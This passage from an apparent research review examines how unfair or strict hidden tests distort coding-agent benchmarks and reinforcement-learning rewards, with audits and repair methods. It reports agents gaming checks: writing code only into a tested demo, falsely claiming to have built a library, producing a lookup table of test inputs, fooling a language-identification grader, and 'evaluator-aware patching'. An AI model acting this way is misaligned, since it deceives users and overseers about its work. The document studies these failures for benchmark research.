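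These passes affect comparisons between agents, because some agents benefit more than others. Wang and colleagues removed the 68 Verified tasks with mismatched issues and pull requests from the results of 131 leaderboard agents, and 84 of the agents changed rank. Most agents scored higher without these tasks, by 2.77 percentage points on average, but at least one scored slightly lower, so it must have done better on the mismatched tasks than on the others. Memory may be the reason, but some mismatches also make a task easier.

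### How a strict test becomes a reward

Developers also use hidden tests to train coding agents through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task and receives a reward, usually 1 if its patch passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes well-rewarded attempts more likely.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

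advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task like pylint-4551. Six draw correct diagrams, but only one of these happens to call its helper `get_annotation`. The average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the attempt that passes gets

(1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +2.6

and each of the others gets

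(0 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −0.4.

| Attempts | Advantage if every correct fix passed | Advantage with the hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, with the tested name | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| 5 correct, with other names | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 wrong | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Training now discourages five correct fixes just as much as the two wrong ones. Correct fixes still do better on average (+0.1 compared with −0.4), because the only attempt that passes is a correct fix. So the model can still learn something about fixing the bug, but the signal is weaker and mixed with one about the name.

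*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such rewards, gives a formula for the weaker lesson. If a grader rejects correct answers at rate ρ⁻ and accepts wrong ones at rate ρ⁺, and these errors are otherwise random, the signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

This applies before the division by the standard deviation. In the example, the tests reject five of six correct fixes and accept no wrong ones, so J is 1/6. Random errors would only slow the model's learning. But a strict test rejects every fix without the right name, so training also pushes the model consistently toward that name.

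If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is 0, every attempt equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. (The standard deviation is then 0 too, so training programs simply set the advantages to 0.) If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that a group of eight has both passes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

For p = 1% this is about 8%, and for p = 1/8 it is about 66%. A test that agents sometimes pass by luck changes the model more than a test that no agent can pass, which mostly wastes computing time.

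### Which faulty tasks reach the model

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured how many SWE-Gym tasks have tests that reject correct fixes. Language models from two families flagged assertions that might do so, then wrote an alternative fix for each and ran the tests on it. The models classified 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) as having such tests. Two of the researchers then checked 45 of the flagged assertions without knowing the models' verdicts. For 33 of them, both found that neither the issue nor the repository specified the detail being tested. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high.

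The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on a sample of 512 tasks. They had already removed tasks with vague issues, but 142 of the 512 still had unfair tests that they couldn't fix by adding to the issue. Before training, the model had failed 57 of these in all eight attempts at each. Those 57 made up 11.1% of the groups during training but 0.9% of the groups with any signal. The other 85, which the model sometimes solved, made up 19.5% of the groups with any signal.

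The 19.5% figure excludes faulty tasks that could be repaired, although the sample still contained them in their original form. But the figure falls to 12.2% when counting only tasks that both model families flagged as faulty.

To see whether the tests had rejected good patches, the researchers removed the suspect assertions from 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and regraded patches that had earned no reward. About 30% then passed. Some of these may still be wrong, because the tests were looser.

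In one of the tasks, pandas-53409, the issue asks the developers of pandas, a data analysis library, to deprecate a way of reading JSON text, but doesn't say how to word the warning. The test requires the developers' wording, including the sentence "To read from a literal string, wrap it in a 'StringIO' object." In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two used this sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. The model may have pieced the sentence together from other warnings in pandas, or it may have remembered it. If the model remembered the sentence, training rewarded it for relying on contamination.

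In getmoto/moto-5137, the issue is a request to split long lists of accounts into pages. The tests also require this for a second list that isn't mentioned in the issue. Of 40 attempts in training, 30 failed only the test for the second list. The only attempt that earned a reward was the one that changed both lists, so training on this task only rewarded doing more than was requested.

### How builders filter training tasks

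Training sets such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench first check tasks the way SWE-bench does, by running the tests on only one correct fix, the reference fix.

Another common step is to drop tasks that the model never solves, but this does little to keep unfair tests from affecting training. In the SWE-Gym sample, 74% of the never-solved tasks had unfair tests that the researchers couldn't repair, compared with 20% of the sometimes-solved ones. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the faulty groups that the model learns from, because it learns nothing from most never-solved tasks. It would also remove hard tasks with fair tests.

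Other builders have language models judge the tasks. SWE-rebench's builders have them rate each task's issue and tests as a whole. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, describes a judge that can explore the repository and run commands. The judge was better at recognizing clear instructions than at recognizing tests that match them, and its most accurate version had F1 scores of 91 and 81 respectively. The team also found many more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved.

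Liu and colleagues filtered 21,099 tasks from three collections, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. The usual check with the reference fix left 17,861. They then had an agent write alternative patches, run the tests on them and compare the results with the issue, which left 7,500. Of these, 1,233 had tests that required something the issue didn't mention, so the agent rewrote those issues. The largest group of rejected tasks, 5,351, had tests that were too lenient. Another 4,028 had tests that were too strict or checked the wrong thing.

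A thorough audit isn't very expensive compared with human review. The SWE-Gym audit cost at least $1.30 per task. Most of the work may be unnecessary, since a single rating by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the final verdict on 91% of the tasks, and one by GPT-6.1 Sol matched it on 95%. The researchers didn't test whether training on tasks filtered with a single rating would work as well.

### Do models learn more from audited tasks?

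SWE-Gym trained the same model on three sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. The first set was the original sample. The second replaced the tasks the model never solved with ones it sometimes solved. The third contained only audited tasks and was as difficult for the model as the first. SWE-Gym then tested the models on tasks from repositories that weren't in the training sets.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
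|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, each of the three runs on audited tasks gained more than any run on original tasks. This would happen by chance one time in 20 if the choice of tasks made no difference, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. The pass-rate filter brought no clear benefit.

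The gap appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 Verified tasks, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks ended at 53.0%. This result is consistent with unfair rewards doing lasting damage, but the audited set also had more hard tasks that the model could learn from, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

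The benchmarks may even understate the harm. Verified also has strict tests, so learning to imitate developers' unstated choices could raise a model's score on it. The researchers assumed that faults in the benchmarks affected all the models equally.

Liu and colleagues also found a benefit. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on their 7,500 curated tasks and compared it with the same model trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed their audit. The model trained on curated tasks scored higher on Verified at all five points they compared. But an unfiltered set would include good tasks as well as rejected ones, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of filtering. Most of the paper's comparisons also rest on single runs. Most of the rejected tasks had lenient tests, not strict ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of unfair tests. *The Verification Horizon* reports gains from filtering on SWE-Bench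 Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual but not on Verified. Its filter removed vague instructions along with mismatched tests, so it doesn't isolate that effect either.

### Could the habits carry over to real use?

These experiments measured benchmark scores, not how the trained models behave with users, so they don't show whether training on underspecified tasks makes an agent more likely to guess or less likely to ask. It arguably should, because nobody answers questions during training. An agent that stops to ask for a missing detail gets no reward, while a guess that is right 10% of the time is rewarded 10% of the time. In real work, the user could have answered in a minute, and a wrong guess may take much longer to find and undo.

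Underspecified tasks reward guessing in situations where a careful developer would ask. Sound tasks don't reward questions either, but the agent has no need to ask any.

A model might also learn what graders tend to reward. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested an extreme version of this with a grader that rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. The models weren't told this rule, and at first they received almost no reward. Then Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, another language model, learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to misidentify the language.

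That rule was easier to learn because it was the same for every question. Hidden names change from task to task, so learning `get_annotation` doesn't help with `edit_only`. If anything carries over, it is more likely to be a general tendency. About half of the faulty SWE-Gym tasks have tests for behavior that the issue doesn't request, so a model could learn to make changes nobody asked for. But it probably learns little from many of these tasks, since only one attempt in 40 at moto-5137 earned a reward.

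Models appear to consider how they will be graded. While working on django-14725, GPT-5.2 wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The Qwen team found what it calls "evaluator-aware patching" in 8.8% of its model's training attempts. Those attempts passed slightly less often than average (56.4% compared with 60.0%), so the patching didn't clearly help, although the model may have used it more on harder tasks. Attempts in which the model retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time. Neither observation shows that underspecified tasks caused the behavior.

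The SWE-Gym training sets are public, so researchers could test this directly. They could train one copy of a model on the original tasks and another on the audited ones, then give both copies new tasks with a missing detail and a user who can answer questions. If the first copy asked fewer questions or made more unrequested changes than the second, the habit would have carried over.

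## How can underspecified tasks be repaired, and what does each repair cost?

A benchmark's builders can repair an underspecified task by giving the agent the missing detail or by changing the tests so they no longer require it. If neither works, they can drop the task. The quickest way to supply the detail is to show the agent the tests.

### Showing the agent the tests

An agent that could read the tests for pylint-4551 would see that they import `get_annotation` and would give its helper that name. But it could also start writing code for the tests instead of for the user.

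*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows how this can happen even when agents can run the tests but not read them. GitHub's Copilot agent was asked to rebuild a data table, written in the web framework React, in another framework, Angular. The agent had the working React version as its specification, so it could look up any unclear behavior. The instructions asked for a library of reusable components, not a one-off demo. Since a library can't run in a browser by itself, the 222 browser tests ran on a demo page that was supposed to use it.

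Ma and colleagues compared three conditions, with three runs each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In one, the agent had no access to the tests. In the other two, it could run them and see each test's name and whether it passed, and in one of those two it was also warned that the tests were a development aid and not the goal. Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and navigating the table.

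| | No access | Access with warning | Access without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | 165–189 | 222 | 222 |
| Runs with part of the library unused or missing | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests passed | 148–173 | 161–222 | 221–222 |
| Runs with part of the library unused or missing | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries but missed many interactive behaviors, which their own unit tests didn't cover. With access, every run scored 221 or 222 except one that never ran the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent had written at least one of the four functions directly into the demo. In one GPT-5.5 run, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. Another run produced only a 1,758-line demo file and no library, yet the agent reported building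 standalone table components.

This evidence comes from a few runs of a single task, and Claude kept using its library in four of its six runs with access. The tests were also unusual in that they couldn't detect whether the demo used the library. SWE-bench's tests call the project's own code, so an agent couldn't bypass it this way, though it could still write special cases for the tested inputs. Showing the tests is therefore safest when they cover everything the user asked for, which they rarely do.

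A compromise is to show some tests and hold back others that add no new requirement. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. (Hamblin and colleagues have a different benchmark of the same name.) The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a held-out test might use all three in one query.

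The same approach could work for pylint-4551. A visible test could import `get_annotation` and show how to call it, while held-out tests check type hints that the agent hasn't seen. The agent would know the function's name but would still have to solve the general problem.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although the fit was loose. In one extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line lookup table of the test inputs.

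An honest but weak agent would also do worse on the held-out tests, because combining features is harder than building them separately. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score and not the user's goal. They also rely on a reference program that passes both sets of tests to show that each task can be solved, but SWE-bench's reference fixes pass its unfair tests too. The method also requires many tests. SpecBench averages 59 visible and 93 held-out tests per task, whereas the median SWE-bench task has only one evaluation test, so someone would have to write more before any could be held back.

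### Stating the missing details

Benchmark builders can keep the tests hidden and add the missing details to the specification, as Scale AI did for SWE-Bench Pro. The specification writers for that benchmark worked from both the reference fix and the tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had language models write the specifications without seeing the fix. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, each drawn from the history of one of 140 Python projects. Within a chain, the agent builds each change on its own earlier work.

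For each request, a model (one of three versions of Claude Opus, or GLM-5.2 during outages) received the commit messages, any linked issues and the changes to the tests. It was instructed to name every module, class and function that the tests use, and to describe the required behavior but not how to implement it. It was also instructed to leave out any requirement the tests don't check, even one stated in the issue. A specification written this way for pylint-4551 would include `get_annotation`. The median specification has 493 words, compared with 143 for an issue in SWE-bench Verified.

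Even specifications written directly from the tests had gaps. Three models from different developers compared each specification with its tests, and it passed only if all three accepted the same text. Only 74.6% passed the first review. Two of the three models then rewrote most of the rest, and these rewrites make up 22.7% of the specifications in the final benchmark.

Cuadron and Gupta had also tested the original specifications by having models attempt them without seeing the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each request eight times, and GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each one Claude never solved. Neither model solved 886 of the 4,404 distinct requests in the final benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta kept these and labeled 575 of them "hard but fair".

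They give several reasons for the label:

- **The reference fix passes the tests.** This rules out a broken test environment but says little about fairness.
- **Models found nothing missing.** Two models looked for behavior that the tests require and the specification omits. Three models later approved the final text, but two of them were the same models that had done the earlier search. All of them could see the tests, which makes it easy to overlook an omission.
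- **Agents pass these requests in the chains.** Each of the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta evaluated passed the never-solved requests only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the previously solved ones.

The results from the chains are the best evidence that most of these requests are now fair, but they also cast doubt on whether "hard" is the right word for them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the ten models, so if the requests had simply been too hard for them, the difference should have been much larger. Some of the earlier failures could be due to problems in the setup of those attempts, or to gaps in the original text that the later review may have filled.

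People have not yet checked a sample of the specifications. Cuadron and Gupta plan to have people review 80 requests, including 30 that were never solved, without seeing the developers' fixes. Until that review is done, "no gap found by models" would be a more accurate label.

Some faults appeared only when agents worked on the chains. In 14 chains whose specifications had passed every review, a model failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. The test depended on how the developers had written an earlier change, so Cuadron and Gupta removed these chains.

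Adding details can also make a specification much longer. One task in *Longtail-SWE* asks for a way to merge statistical summaries in a Julia library. The original issue has 68 words, while the repaired version has 401 and explains, for example, which value to keep when two summaries contain the same entry. The tests didn't change, so an agent given the original issue had to guess these rules. Stating them makes the task fairer but leaves less for the agent to work out, as Gabor warned.

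Builders sometimes also remove text to avoid giving away the solution. In 56 of Longtail-SWE's 202 tasks, an auditing agent hid passages it took to be hints about the implementation, including a user's list of three ways to stop a library from taking over an app's logging. Hiding a suggestion could create a new gap if it is the only clue to the behavior the tests expect.

### Rewriting the tests

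When a requirement is arbitrary, it usually makes more sense to remove it from the tests than to add it to the specification. *Longtail-SWE* does this in a cycle. A coding agent attempts the task, and a judge model decides whether the agent or the task is at fault. If the task is at fault, another agent revises the tests or adds to the description. The cycle continues until three different judge models accept the task.

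The three Claude Opus 5.5 patches that failed until Longtail-SWE's builders loosened a test were written for amoc-193. The task is to make an Erlang program accept descriptions written as binaries, the format Elixir uses for strings, as well as the older character lists. The original tests also required the program to convert the character lists to binaries, which wasn't in the issue. The repaired tests check only that the program still processes the lists.

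The task cardano-ledger-5671 had the opposite problem. The issue asks for the `NoThunks` instances to be removed from error types throughout the project, but the original tests checked only a handful of those types. One of Claude's patches left five instances in place and still passed. The repaired tests check many more types, and the patch now fails five of the 74 checks.

To measure the overall effect, Longtail-SWE regraded three of Claude's patches for each of the 63 tasks whose descriptions hadn't changed. The number that passed rose from 55 of 189 (29.1%) to 127 (67.2%). Some patches may have gone from pass to fail, as in the Cardano task, but far more went from fail to pass.

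The increase may be somewhat exaggerated because the repairers could study agents' attempts, including Claude's patches, and may have written tests that suit those patches. Aggarwal and Hu avoided this by not showing the patches to the model that loosened their tests. But Longtail-SWE's repairs could also tighten tests, which makes it less likely that wrong patches account for most of the increase.

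The process is expensive. Tasks went through an average of 4.2 rounds of repair. The initial audit used about 2.8 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), each judgment 0.7 million and each repair 3.3 million. That makes roughly

2.8 + 4.2 × (0.7 + 3.3) ≈ 20 million tokens

per task, not counting the coding agents' attempts.

The judges also send many sound tasks for repair. Two engineers who reviewed 65 tasks together concluded that 51 were faulty and 14 were sound. The judges caught 49 of the faulty tasks but also rejected seven of the sound ones. Unnecessary repairs cost money and could introduce new faults. (The engineers had a hard time too. Before discussing their notes, they agreed on only 40 of the 65 tasks.)

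The judges had accepted all 237 tasks selected for the benchmark, but the builders dropped another 35 after examining the evaluation results. Some of these tasks had tests that conflicted with the reference fix or didn't check the requested feature, and nobody could repair them without changing what they were about.

### Letting the agent ask

A developer who is missing a detail would normally ask for it. A benchmark can allow this by having a language model play the user.

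*Ambig-SWE* compares three versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent gets the full issue, a summary without the details, or the summary and a simulated user it can question. The user knows only the full issue and which files need changes, and replies that it doesn't have the information if asked about anything else. When the agents had to ask questions, they solved up to 74% more tasks than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks this way as it did with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 solved only 54% as many. The agents rarely asked questions unless they were instructed to.

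In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) replaced each issue with a short opening request, and agents had to get the remaining details through conversation. They also built an agent that lists the details it needs, marks the unknown ones and asks about them. With GPT-5-mini, this agent solved 58.8% of the tasks, compared with 34.3% for a standard coding agent that could ask questions but rarely did.

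To check how much the answers mattered, they ran their agent on 50 tasks with a user who stopped responding after the opening request.

| Model | User answers | User stops answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 44% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 38% | 26% |

Questions take up the user's time, and asking more of them doesn't always help. King and Flanigan describe a simple task in which GPT-5 sent a long list of questions and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 didn't follow up on how to handle invalid inputs, and its code ignored them when it should have raised an exception.

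In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask fewer and better questions. They first removed selected kinds of information from issues, which lowered an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then rewarded the model for asking about information that seemed to matter for success and that a user could plausibly provide. The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with the small model's questions, about the same as with GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

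These results show that agents can recover information deliberately removed from an issue, but not that asking would repair an underspecified task, whose missing detail was never in the issue. A simulated user who knows only Slak's ticket about the crashing date form can't tell the agent to return `"0-0-0"`. Vijayvargiya and colleagues would classify the agent's question as unanswerable because the full issue doesn't contain the answer.

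Zhou and colleagues likewise object that the omissions in Dialogue-SWEBench are artificial. The clarifications they take from the merged pull requests could give a simulated user more to say. But this user would know things that a real one might not, and could reveal parts of the fix.

Even a user who knew everything could help only if the agent asked the right question. An agent fixing the date form might well ask what to return for an impossible date. But an agent that makes pylint draw the correct diagrams by extending existing code has no reason to ask about the name of a helper it isn't writing. Asking is therefore most useful when the agent knows it has a choice to make. Requirements like the helper name `get_annotation` are better removed from the tests.

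### Discarding tasks or writing new ones

Discarding doubtful tasks takes little effort, but it makes a benchmark smaller and usually easier. When OpenAI screened SWE-bench, it removed nearly 90% of the tasks that annotators expected to take more than an hour. *Longtail-SWE* cites a similar observation from SWE-bench Multilingual, that requiring clear descriptions and unambiguous tests favors tasks that need only small changes.

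The loss matters most when tasks are scarce. Longtail-SWE covers 13 languages that few other benchmarks include, such as Haskell and Kotlin. Starting from the same 3,261 candidates, an earlier method that mostly filters out faulty tasks would have kept 68 of the final 202 tasks. Removing one request from a chain can also make its neighbors unusable. Cuadron and Gupta discarded 62 requests whose specifications remained in dispute and lost another 560 because the remaining runs of requests were too short.

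Writing new tasks avoids many of these problems, because the author can decide what to require before writing the tests. Ding found almost no hidden names in tasks that people had written for their tests, and OpenAI now recommends having experienced developers write benchmarks from scratch. Such tasks can still be large. In DeepSWE, Datacurve's hand-built benchmark, the specifications average 302 words and the reference fixes average 701 lines, according to a comparison by Cuadron and Gupta.

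Skilled people have to write and check every task, so these benchmarks tend to be small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so its scores have a margin of error of about ±9 percentage points, compared with about ±4 for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. Tasks written for a benchmark also come with clearer requests than most users would write, so they measure how well an agent carries out a good specification, but not how it would handle a typical GitHub issue.

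### Reporting the score

Repairs make scores harder to compare. Claude's patches for the 63 Longtail-SWE tasks scored either 29.1% or 67.2%, depending only on which version of the tests was used. A leaderboard should therefore state which version it uses. The Longtail-SWE release includes the original and repaired descriptions and tests, along with the agents' attempts, so others can check the repairs and regrade the patches.

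Many benchmarks will stay partly unrepaired, and for these Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated interface details the tests require, what the builders did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would report a second score for that part.

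Aggarwal and Hu's results show how much a second score could change. On average, the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the 117 tasks that their judges flagged and 88% of the other 383. That gives

(117 × 31% + 383 × 88%) / 500 ≈ 75%

for the whole benchmark, 13 percentage points below the score on the unflagged tasks.

The judges flagged hard tasks more often than easy ones, so someone who saw only the higher score, 88%, might think the agents were better at difficult work than they are. Reporting both scores, with the number of tasks at each level of difficulty, would show how the two sets differ. The builders should also choose the cleaner subset before they see the results and publish the list of tasks, so that nobody can pick a subset that favors a particular model.

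Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE without explaining what the tasks were or how it had vetted them.

Publishing a detailed audit trail could contaminate a benchmark, because a list of the names that the hidden tests expect would reveal answers. This matters little for SWE-bench, whose tests and fixes are already public. The builders of a private benchmark could publish the number of faulty tasks and the kinds of faults, and let outside auditors see the rest.
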